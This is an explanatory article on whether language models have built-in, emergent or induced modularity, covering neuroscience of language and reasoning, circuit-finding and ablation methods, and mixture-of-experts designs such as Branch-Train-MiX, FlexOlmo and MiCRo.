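# Built-in and emergent modularity in neural language models, and whether modularity can be induced

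## What modularity means and the two routes to it

Modularity is the degree to which separate parts of a system do separate jobs. A car is fairly modular, since a mechanic can take out the radio and the brakes still work. Neural networks are harder to judge because training sets their connections, and there is no list of what each part does. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn to predict text and in the process pick up grammar, arithmetic, facts about the world and some skill at guessing what people are thinking. They may use the same parts of the network for all of these abilities, or different parts for different ones. Researchers want to know which, and whether changing the training could separate the abilities more cleanly. If the abilities are separate, engineers could in principle inspect, update or leave out one without disturbing the rest.

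### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then gives a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer has attention heads and a feedforward network, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. For example, the choice between "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" depends on "keys" being plural, and attention can carry that information forward. The MLP then processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron *i* takes the dot product of the incoming vector *x* and a stored vector *kᵢ*, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies a second stored vector *vᵢ* by the result.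 The MLP's output is the sum over all neurons, *y* = Σ σ(*x*·*kᵢ*) *vᵢ*, so an experimenter can switch off a neuron by dropping its term.

Attention heads and feedforward networks add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later components read. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, therefore draw the transformer as a graph in which every component connects to those after it. This design does not separate components into groups. A standard transformer is also dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token.

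Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and each error leads to a small change in its parameters. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on new data, often for a narrower purpose.

### Structure without function, and function without structure

From here on, "module" means a part of a network that does one kind of job and that an experimenter can remove with little effect on other jobs. Modularity is a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses "modular" only for systems with very pronounced functional specialisation, without a sharp cut-off.

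That definition concerns function, or what the parts do. People also use "modular" for structure, or how the parts connect. A network is structurally modular if its units fall into groups with many connections inside and few between. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a very small network to test whether one kind of modularity can be inferred from the other. It has two halves of 100 neurons, each densely connected inside, and each half sees its own image of a handwritten digit. The network must return one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and one is even. The obvious division of labour is for each half to recognise its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

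Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that are present. This fixes a standard measure of structural modularity, *Q* = ½ · (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to ½ for two unconnected halves. With a tenth of the cross-connections in place, *Q* is already about 0.41, and the wiring diagram clearly shows two modules. Yet on two of the three measures of specialisation, the halves only began to specialise once *Q* passed 0.49, which means fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections. The third measure rose earlier, at around 0.4. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a later version with smaller modules, found that the inputs mattered too. When the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules did not specialise, since a module could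 infer a good deal about one digit from the other. These toy recurrent networks are far from language models, but they show that structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity.

The reverse case needs only two neurons. Suppose a network computes two unrelated quantities, *a* and *b*. It could store *a* in the first neuron and *b* in the second, or it could equally store (*a* + *b*)/√2 in the first and (*a* − *b*)/√2 in the second. In the mixed version, silencing either neuron damages both quantities, and no grouping of the neurons separates them. The quantities are still separable, because deleting the direction in which both neurons increase together removes *a* and leaves *b* intact.

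Something like this happens in trained networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, took small recurrent networks trained on a set of cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between pairs of tasks, in which one piece of damage impairs the first task and spares the second, and another does the opposite. In networks with a smooth "tanh" activation function, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 when they removed the neurons that seemed most specialised. It rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the space of activity, as in the two-neuron example, and to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear changes. A more flexible search will find a split more easily, which is a good reason to score the splits, as they did, by ablation (removing a part and seeing what breaks) on data held out from the search.

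The architecture of a dense transformer determines very little about its modularity. Every component can pass information to every later one, so any modules must be found in what the trained components do, and they may not correspond to neurons.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence, and much of the recent work on which jobs separate modules might handle starts from this distinction. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, or that a plural subject takes "are" even when a singular noun stands next to the verb. Functional competence is using language in the world, which draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation as a story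 unfolds, and social understanding.

Mahowald and colleagues divide meaning between formal and functional competence. They count the meanings of words, and how those meanings combine in a sentence, as formal, and general knowledge of the things the words refer to as functional. In one of their examples, a model can treat "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English but fail to conclude that the semantics has improved when it learns that the syntax has.

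They draw the line here because the human brain seems to be divided in the same place. Neuroscientists find a person's language network by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. The regions that respond more to sentences lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports that they do so whether people are reading passively, answering questions or judging sentiment. In the studies that Mahowald and colleagues review, the same regions respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or work out what someone else believes. Evidence also comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to speak or understand language, can still play chess and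 do sums.

The newest evidence on reasoning comes from *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers in a scanner inferred the rule that turned one list of numbers into another (for instance, [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]) or judged whether a syllogism was valid. The language network responded no more strongly to harder syllogisms than to easier ones. It responded reliably when people inferred a rule, but the effect of sentences was more than four times as large. Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., who performed at or near chance on several grammar tests and had marked trouble telling who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40, in line with healthy people. On a standard puzzle with geometric patterns, S.A. scored 2.3 standard deviations above the average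 for his age and G.S. scored 1.8 above.

But a brain region can be active during a task without being needed for it. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) showed people drawings of likely and unlikely events, such as a policeman arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a policeman. The language network responded robustly to the drawings, yet two men with global aphasia judged how likely the events were nearly as well as healthy people did. Someone who looked only at the scans would have wrongly concluded that the task requires the language network, and someone who looks only at which neurons in a model are active can make the same mistake.

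A second complication is that there are very few patients. S.A. appears to be the same man in both studies, since the initials, illness and age at onset all match. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that reasoning is impaired, not preserved, in people who cannot produce meaningful language or match single words to pictures. It argues that the well-known cases of preserved reasoning are mostly people who have lost grammar but may have kept some inner speech. Kean and colleagues reply to such findings that strokes do not follow functional boundaries, so damage to language areas often extends to neighbouring ones, and a clean dissociation is therefore more informative than a correlation. That seems right, but it does not answer the point about inner speech, since the failures they stress in S.A. and G.S. are failures of grammar.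 Hanna and colleagues cite other critics who object to the heavy reliance on scanning or doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated.

Functional competence draws on several separate systems in the brain. Kean and colleagues found that inferring rules engages the "multiple demand" network, a set of regions active in many kinds of effortful thinking, while judging syllogisms relies on different areas. Social reasoning has its own network. For this reason, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, object that a two-way split groups together capacities that are separate in the brain, and they look for four domains in language models instead of two.

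Mahowald and colleagues conjecture, based on the human brain, that models that master language use would "require or benefit from" separate mechanisms for the two competences. They call this a speculation at one point, but later write that successful models "will need to be *modular*", and then grant that a system without the division could in theory behave the same way. The evidence supports only the cautious version of the claim, because a single example, the human brain, can show that a division of labour is one way to build a competent language user but not that it is the only way.

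### Two routes, and a disputed case

Mahowald and colleagues name two ways a model might come to have such a division. Architectural modularity means building distinct modules into a system, each responsible for a different goal. Their examples include a transformer with a separate memory attached, a system with vision, language and reasoning modules that answers questions about pictures, and a language model that calls a calculator. Emergent modularity develops through training, from the data and the objective, without anyone building it into the architecture.

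Hanna and colleagues restate the second route and add the model's inductive bias. Many settings of a network's parameters would fit the training data about equally well, and inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at some of them rather than others. Mahowald and colleagues had already hinted at a role for inductive bias when they suggested that an architecture could encourage specialised parts. But including it blurs the boundary between the two routes, because designers choose the architecture. Saha and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but they count inductive biases that encourage specialisation as built-in and keep "emergent" for networks that lack them.

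This matters most in the mixture of experts, a design now common in large models. It replaces the feedforward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of their outputs, weighted by those scores. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains models in which such a layer has 128 experts and runs eight of them on each token.

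Researchers disagree about whether mixtures of experts are an architectural or an emergent form of modularity. Mahowald and colleagues (2024) list them under the emergent route, as a design that pushes experts toward different computations. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) call them "explicit" modular networks and look for emergent modularity inside ordinary dense models instead. Han and colleagues also treat them as an exception to the rule that standard networks have no built-in modularity, although one of them, Evelina Fedorenko, also co-wrote the Mahowald paper.

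The disagreement is mostly about words, and distinguishing structure from function resolves it. Designers decide that there will be 128 experts and where each one begins and ends, but training determines what each expert does, and it may divide the work badly or in a way that matches no human category. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) calls a part that the designer hardcoded a "block" and a part that has a function of its own a "module". A mixture of experts always has blocks, but whether it has modules has to be tested, and two surveys give reason not to assume that it does. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes work on systems of parallel modules in which end-to-end training alone failed to produce good specialisation. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) notes that learned routing often performs worse than fixed routing.

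From here on, "architectural modularity" refers only to cases where designers supply both the parts and their intended jobs. For example, some projects sort the training text into labelled domains such as mathematics or biomedicine and train a separate expert on each. If the experts in an ordinary mixture of experts become specialised during training, that specialisation counts as emergent, even though designers built the division into experts.

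"Induced modularity" is the deliberate form of the emergent route, in which a training rule is designed to produce specialised parts but leaves their specialisms to form during training. This fits the usage of Wang and colleagues, who put "emergent modularity" in their title and describe their method as an objective "to induce modularity". Their rule makes all the tokens of a document choose from the same limited pool of experts, but the model isn't told which documents are about mathematics.

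## How researchers locate a module and test it

Specialization that forms during training isn't labeled, so researchers have to work out which parts of the network a task depends on, and then whether other tasks depend on the same parts. Most recent tests on language models follow roughly the same steps. Researchers run the model on pairs of nearly identical inputs and score each part by how much it contributes to the difference in the answers. They keep the highest-scoring parts for each task, compare these sets across tasks, and then switch parts off to see what stops working. The choices they make at each step can change the result.

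### Minimal pairs

"The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Two inputs like these, which differ in one detail that changes the right answer, form a minimal pair. A model does mostly the same computation on both, such as looking up "cabinet", so comparing the two runs cancels out the shared part and leaves mainly the handling of singular and plural.

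A task consists of many such pairs and a metric that measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Here the metric could be the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. Han and colleagues keep only the pairs on which the model gets both versions right, since a model that cannot do a task may have no mechanism for it. They also require both inputs to have the same number of tokens, so the two runs line up position by position.

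Researchers studying nominally the same task may be looking for different mechanisms if they choose different alternative inputs. In a much-studied task called indirect object identification, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should answer "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that if the alternative input swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which differs from producing the right name.

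### Scoring every part

The direct way to score a part is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on the original input, replaces the part's output (its activation) with the value from the alternative run, and records how far the metric falls. This takes a separate run for every part. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, already has 32,491 edges, or connections between components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024, *AtP*) count 2.7 billion neurons to test in a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token.

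Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. For a part with activation *z* and a task metric *m*,

score = (*z*_original − *z*_alternative) × ∂*m*/∂*z*

The last term is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. One run on each input gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every part. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and the gradient is 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, the estimated fall in the metric if its activation changed from 3 to 1. A neuron that responds differently to "key" and "keys" but doesn't influence the verb scores about zero, because its gradient is near zero. So does a neuron that influences the verb but has the same activation for both words. For an attention head, whose output is a vector, the multiplication becomes a dot product.

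The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, which it isn't. Suppose the metric rises one for one with the neuron's activation *z* until *z* reaches 1 and is flat after that, and that *z* is 3 on the original input and 0 on the alternative. The swap would lower the metric by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero and the method misses the neuron. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in attention, where a weight close to its maximum hardly responds to small changes. They also describe how the method can miss a part that helps the right answer directly but hurts it through later layers. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the score far too low. They recommend running real activation patching on the highest-scoring parts, which removes those with inflated scores but does not recover the ones that attribution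 patching missed.

Integrated gradients help with flat regions by averaging the gradient at several points between the alternative and the original. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and zero afterwards, so the average is ⅓ and the score is 3 × ⅓ = 1, the correct value. With only five evenly spaced points, the score would be 0.6, still much better than zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's 2024 version blends the two inputs themselves in five steps. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching produced useless circuits until they allowed it 1,000 edges, and the integrated version avoided this problem.

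In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error in plain attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds to the swap, not to the swapped part itself. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th in importance by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Their correction adds ½ δᵀ*H*δ to the estimate, where δ is the change in activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, which describes how the gradient changes. With this correction, the head ranked 12th.

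*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which argued for using attribution patching to find circuits, reports only a loose correlation between the method's scores and real patching scores (*R*² = 0.27). Even so, Mueller and colleagues found attribution methods to be among the best available for locating circuits. The scores are weak measurements and are best used to draw up a shortlist.

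### From a shortlist to a circuit

Han and colleagues keep the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Hanna and colleagues instead look for a circuit, a small subgraph of the model that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on the task. They build it from the highest-scoring edges, using only as many as they need to reproduce that behaviour.

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit does the job. The experimenter runs the model on the original input but gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the alternative input. If *m_C* is the metric in that condition, *m* the metric for the intact model and *m*₀ the metric when every edge carries its alternative value, then

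faithfulness = (*m_C* − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

Suppose the intact model scores 0.9 on subject–verb agreement, the fully patched model scores −0.7, and the circuit scores 0.66. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.66 + 0.7)/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.85, which is the cut-off Hanna and colleagues use. Requiring a faithfulness of 1 would add many edges that have little effect.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that push the model towards the wrong answer. Whether that is good depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for finding everything that affects it, and they propose a separate measure for each. The shortlists differ in the same way. Han and colleagues keep only neurons with positive scores, while Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their scores and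 so include the harmful ones. Their results are not directly comparable, both for this reason and because one team counts neurons and the other mainly counts edges.

### Comparing two tasks

Researchers usually measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two sets share divided by the number of different parts they contain together. If a grammar circuit has 100 edges, an arithmetic circuit has 400, and they share 50, then together they contain 450 different edges and the IoU is 50/450 = 0.11. This value is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the arithmetic circuit contained the whole grammar circuit, the IoU would only be 100/400 = 0.25.

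Recall, the share of one circuit that the other contains, is less sensitive to this. Its value depends on which circuit's share is measured. The arithmetic circuit contains 50% of the grammar circuit, while the grammar circuit contains 12.5% of the arithmetic circuit. Recall's weakness is that a large circuit tends to contain much of any small one.

Fifty shared edges is far more than chance would produce. If both circuits came from GPT-2 small and consisted of edges drawn at random, they would share about one (100 × 400 / 32,491). But circuits for unrelated tasks could also easily exceed chance, because every circuit has to run from the input to the output, and parts of that route may serve almost any task. In their 2024 experiments on GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that edge overlaps between 0.05 and 0.15 were common even for largely unrelated tasks, so the invented example's overlap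 of 0.11 would be unremarkable there.

Low overlap between two tasks' circuits can also be partly noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for the same task with resampled data, reworded prompts and different settings, and got markedly different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for a single task activate distinct circuits. So low overlap between a grammar circuit and an arithmetic circuit means little unless researchers also measure how much grammar circuits from repeated searches overlap with each other.

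Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit found for one task works on another, instead of counting the parts their circuits share. Researchers run the first task's circuit on the second task with everything outside it patched, and compute faithfulness as before. In the 2024 experiments, cross-task faithfulness generally rose with overlap, but the relationship was weaker when overlap was moderate. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains part of the difference. It also matters which parts two circuits share, because a few edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, are often indispensable.

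### Switching parts off

The definition of a module requires that a model can do without the parts in question. Overlap and faithfulness don't show whether it can, so researchers test this with ablation. Ablation replaces a part's output instead of deleting it, because later layers still take a number from every part as input. The experimenter therefore has to choose the replacement value.

Zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, is simple but can do damage unrelated to the part's function. If a neuron's activation stays close to 40 whatever the input, it carries almost no information, but the later layers have adjusted to it. Setting it to zero gives them an input they never received in training, and performance might collapse on every task. Real models contain such outliers. Hanna and colleagues cite work in which some neurons had activations up to 20 times larger than others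 in the same layer, and in which merely storing their values imprecisely was disastrous. They argue that this could explain an earlier finding of "language network" neurons, because a search for large differences in activation tends to pick out outliers, and zeroing those would harm performance on almost any task.

Mean ablation replaces the part's activation with its average over a dataset. This would be harmless for the neuron at 40, as it should be. Averages can still produce combinations of activations that no real input would.

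Patched ablation uses the part's activation on the alternative input, so the value is one that the part really takes. But it pushes the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing information, which makes the drops in accuracy larger. When Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one language task in a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on other language tasks, accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points with patching, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means. Differences in effect size between papers may therefore partly reflect which method each used.

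In a mixture of experts, the experimenter can also set an expert's router score to minus infinity, so that the router never picks it and other experts take its place.

Redundancy causes trouble for all of these methods. If either of two heads can copy a name, removing one does nothing, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes something close to this in language models. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads across several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually partial and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. A large drop after ablation is therefore better evidence that a component matters than no drop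 is evidence that it doesn't. A faithful circuit may also be sufficient for a task without being necessary, because the model may have another circuit that can do the same task.

### Selectivity and random controls

If removing (ablating) some neurons cuts a model's arithmetic accuracy by 20 points, those neurons might be an arithmetic module. But accuracy could also fall because every task relies on them, or because arithmetic is so fragile that removing any neurons would hurt it. To rule out the first alternative, researchers check for selectivity, meaning that the ablation harms arithmetic much more than other tasks. To rule out the second, they remove random sets of neurons of the same size and check that this does less damage.

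Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, made this an explicit rule before running their main ablations. They removed groups of 16 experts from a model with 128 and measured the rise in loss, which is how poorly the model predicts the next token on average. A group passes if the rise on its own kind of text exceeds the average for random groups by more than two standard deviations, and if the worst rise on related kinds of text is at most a third of the rise on its own kind.

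The experts most associated with Arabic pass the test. Removing them raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80, above the threshold of 0.64 set by the random groups. The worst effect on another language was 0.43, on English, which is below the limit of 0.60 (a third of 1.80).

Disabling the Chinese group raised the loss on Chinese by 0.63, above the random threshold of 0.42, so these experts do matter for Chinese. But the group fails the test because the loss on English rose by 0.37, well over the limit of 0.21. The general reasoning group fails the first part of the test, since disabling it raised the loss on general reasoning by 0.10, less than the random threshold of 0.19.

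The one-third limit is a convention, and a stricter or looser one would change how borderline cases are classified. Matching on size alone is a fairly weak control. Outlier neurons are rare, so random sets will seldom contain one, and a set chosen for its large activations could beat them all without having a specific function. A better control would match the random sets on typical activation and layer as well as size.

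### Why the measures can disagree

Overlap gives every part the same weight. Two circuits could share only 10 edges out of several hundred and still do well on each other's tasks, if those 10 account for most of the performance. They could also share most of their edges and fail on each other's tasks because each lacks one edge that the other task requires. Cross-task faithfulness is a better guide to whether two tasks share a function, and Hanna and colleagues defend it by arguing that it gives more credit for parts with larger effects. It can also mislead, since a circuit can score well on another task partly by leaving out parts that would have interfered.

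Ablation can give a different result from both other measures. For example, a grammar circuit might be able to handle pronouns when everything else is patched, even though the intact model normally handles them elsewhere. Cross-task faithfulness would then be high, but removing the circuit would not hurt the model's performance on pronouns. Of the three measures, only selective ablation directly tests whether a part is separable.

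To support a claim about a grammar module, researchers need to show that different grammar tasks depend on the same parts of the model, and that the model can still do arithmetic when those parts are removed. Low overlap between the parts used for grammar and arithmetic is not enough, because it would be expected both if each had its own module and if every task, including every grammar task, used its own scattered set of parts.

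## Modules that designers build in

The surest way to keep two jobs separate is to give them to two programs. Many working systems do this by combining a language model with a searchable document store, a calculator, a planner or a code interpreter. The model uses these tools by writing text to them.

### One query through a system of separate parts

Suppose someone asks a company's assistant, "What rent will we pay on the Leeds office next financial year?" The language model receives the question and a description of the available tools. The lease isn't in its training text, so it writes a search request, "Leeds office lease rent". The memory store compares those words with its documents and returns the closest passages. One of them gives a rent of £4,350 a month, rising by 3% when the new financial year starts. The model receives this passage and writes a line of code, 4350 * 1.03 * 12.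 The interpreter receives only that line and returns 53766. The model receives this number and replies, "£53,766".

The store and the interpreter are clearly modules. If an engineer disconnects the interpreter, the system can still find leases and write good English, and if the rent changes, someone can correct the document without retraining anything. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues for building AI agents from separate cognitive modules partly because developers could retrain or upgrade one without overhauling the rest. It also warns against confusing kinds of input with kinds of thinking, since a system that handles images, text and audio doesn't necessarily have separate parts for memory and reasoning.

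But in the example, the language model still had to choose the search terms, find the relevant clause and turn it into a formula. If it had written 4350 * 0.03 * 12, the interpreter would have correctly returned 1566, but the answer would have been badly wrong. A planner has the same limitation. Given a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, it returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, but the model usually has to write those inputs from the user's request.

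Adding a calculator also leaves the model's own arithmetic in place. The system gains an arithmetic module, but the model may still use the same neurons for arithmetic and grammar. To separate those two functions, designers have to divide the network itself.

### Experts trained on separate subjects

A mixture of experts is already divided into modules, and designers can specialise each one by sorting the training text by subject. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained one on maths, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the models. The four experts in each layer are the feedforward networks of the three copies and of the original model, which serves as a generalist. They averaged the copies' remaining parameters, including the attention weights, added a new router that picks two experts per token, and trained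 the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

The specialists became much worse at some tasks outside their specialty. The maths copy's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 14.7 to 39.5, but its score on trivia questions fell from 58.5 to 37.1. The combined model kept most of the gains without these losses. Its average over two maths tests was 27.4, up from 8.6 for the original model, and its average on code rose from 16.8 to 34.0. A dense model trained on the same data averaged 18.3 on maths and 25.8 on code, though it also used fewer parameters per token.

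A fairer comparison is with a mixture of experts that starts from four identical copies and has no assigned subjects. It averaged 47.3 across all the tests with slightly more computing, while Branch-Train-MiX averaged 47.9. Most of the improvement over the dense model therefore seems to come from simply having experts. Separate training mainly reduced communication between machines, which let Sukhbaatar and colleagues process about twice as much text with the same budget.

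The experts only partly kept their assigned subjects. The router sent code problems mostly to the code expert and factual questions mostly to the Wikipedia expert, but it sent the maths problems in GSM8K mainly to the code expert and the generalist. These results were obtained with load balancing, an extra term in the training objective that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. Without it, the router relied heavily on the maths expert and hardly used the code expert.

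Branch-Train-MiX needs all the data in one place for its final stage. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement so that organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their documents. It starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner builds a mixture of two experts, both copies of the public model's feedforward networks, then freezes one copy and trains the other on private data. The attention layers also stay frozen. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen copy, it is easier to combine with experts that were trained separately. In a four-expert version, a variant without this step averaged 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full method.

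The router comes in pieces too. Its score for an expert is the dot product of the token's vector with a vector belonging to that expert, **r**ᵢ·**x**. Each owner sets **r**ᵢ to the average embedding of some of their documents (an embedding is a vector that summarises a text's content) and then adjusts it while training the expert. Combining the experts just means stacking these vectors into one table. One problem is that each expert has only competed with the public one, never with the other newcomers. Shi and colleagues correct for this by adding a negative number *b*ᵢ to each newcomer's score, so that it must beat the public expert by some margin:

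**r**ᵢ·**x** + *b*ᵢ > **r**_public·**x**

The full model has a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. The private datasets are simulated, but Shi and colleagues kept them separate during training. The model averaged 52.4 on their tests, or 51.3 without an optional step that tunes the router on public documents resembling the private ones. The public model averaged 42.4, and the best earlier way of combining specialists averaged 47.6.

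FlexOlmo also passes a direct test of separability, at least for one expert. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on unrelated tasks. An owner who withdraws permission can have their expert deleted the same way, without retraining.

### What the subject labels cost

Keeping the data apart lowers performance compared with training jointly on all of it. In the four-expert experiments, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, and a jointly trained mixture averaged 51.5. Shi and colleagues call this a slight shortfall, but on code the joint model scored 27.0 and FlexOlmo 17.3. The code specialist alone scored 22.4, so FlexOlmo did not make full use of its code expert. However, the joint model used twice as much training compute. With equal compute, and therefore half the data, it averaged 46.3, below FlexOlmo.

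Skills also don't divide neatly by subject label. In Branch-Train-MiX, training on maths raised a coding score from 12.8 to 25.0, and the maths specialist did better than the others on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. In FlexOlmo, no specialist beat the public model on nine multiple-choice tests as a group, yet the combined model did. People have to choose the subjects before training, and they can easily miss useful divisions. Wang and colleagues' EMO avoids this choice by using document boundaries instead of subject labels.

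Subject labels are also too coarse to separate language from thought, or one kind of thinking from another. A maths textbook contains grammar, facts and social conventions as well as calculations, and an expert trained on maths text can learn all of them. Removing that expert might show that the model has a part for maths documents without showing that it has a part for mathematical reasoning.

### The Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners

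AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, label text sentence by sentence, according to the kind of thinking it involves. Their model, MiCRo, has four experts in every layer, each named after a job and modelled on a network in the human brain:

- The language expert corresponds to the language network.
- The logic expert corresponds to the multiple demand network, for effortful thinking.
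- The social expert corresponds to the theory of mind network, which people use to work out what others believe and intend.
- The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember, imagine or connect events over a long story.

The match with the brain is loose. For example, the logic expert's training data mixes maths, physics and formal logic, but Kean and colleagues found that people use different brain areas to infer rules and to judge syllogisms.

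To build the model, AlKhamissi and colleagues take a trained transformer and copy each whole layer four times, so every expert has both its own attention and its own feedforward network. The router sends each token to one expert per layer. This keeps the computation per token close to the original model's, but the new model stores several times as many parameters.

Training has three stages. The first uses only 3,055 examples, drawn from 19 existing datasets on reasoning, social understanding and world knowledge. OpenAI's o1 model wrote step-by-step answers for most of them, and GPT-4o assigned each sentence to one of the four experts. For example, it might assign a sentence about what a character believes to the social expert and a sum in the next sentence to the logic expert. During this stage, the labels determine which expert processes each token, and only the experts' parameters change.

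In the second stage, the researchers freeze the experts and train the router on the same examples. The objective is still to predict the next token, so the router learns which experts help with that and isn't scored on matching the labels. It now mixes the outputs of two experts per token, which worked better than picking one.

The third stage trains the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples of instructions and responses, with no expert labels. This could easily have erased the division of labour learned earlier from a few thousand labelled examples, since nothing in the objective protects it. But in the 1-billion-parameter model that AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked, the routing stayed nearly the same throughout.

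In the finished models, arithmetic goes mainly to the logic expert and social situations to the social expert. Early layers use the language expert for almost everything, and later layers shift to the other experts, though no one trained the model to divide its layers this way. This evidence is a little circular, because GPT-5 wrote the test questions from the same descriptions of the brain networks that had guided the labelling. A better check used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for an unrelated study. The more a sentence was about mental states, the more likely the router was to choose the social expert, with a correlation of 0.7.

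AlKhamissi and colleagues compared MiCRo with a dense model and with a mixture of the same design that skipped the staged training. All three saw the same amount of data. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on GSM8K, harder maths problems (Minerva Math), MMLU, and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH):

| Base model | Version | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
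| Llama-3.2-1B | Dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| | Mixture without staged training | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| | Mixture without staged training | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

According to its abstract, MiCRo "outperforms or matches comparable baselines". It clearly beats the other mixture with the smaller base model, and on GSM8K with the larger one. But it trails the dense model on seven of the eight scores, sometimes by less than the margin of error, and has far more parameters to store. After further training on people's preferences between answers, it was slightly ahead of a dense model in two comparisons, with average scores of 26.8 against 25.4 and 31.0 against 30.1. The staged training seems to repair most of the damage from splitting the model,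 without making it reliably better than one that was never split.

The ablations are more impressive. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on both maths tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. On MMLU and BBH, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. Removing the language expert hurt performance on nearly everything. That fits its role in the early layers, but the language expert isn't a module in the sense used here, because the rest of the model can't work properly without it.

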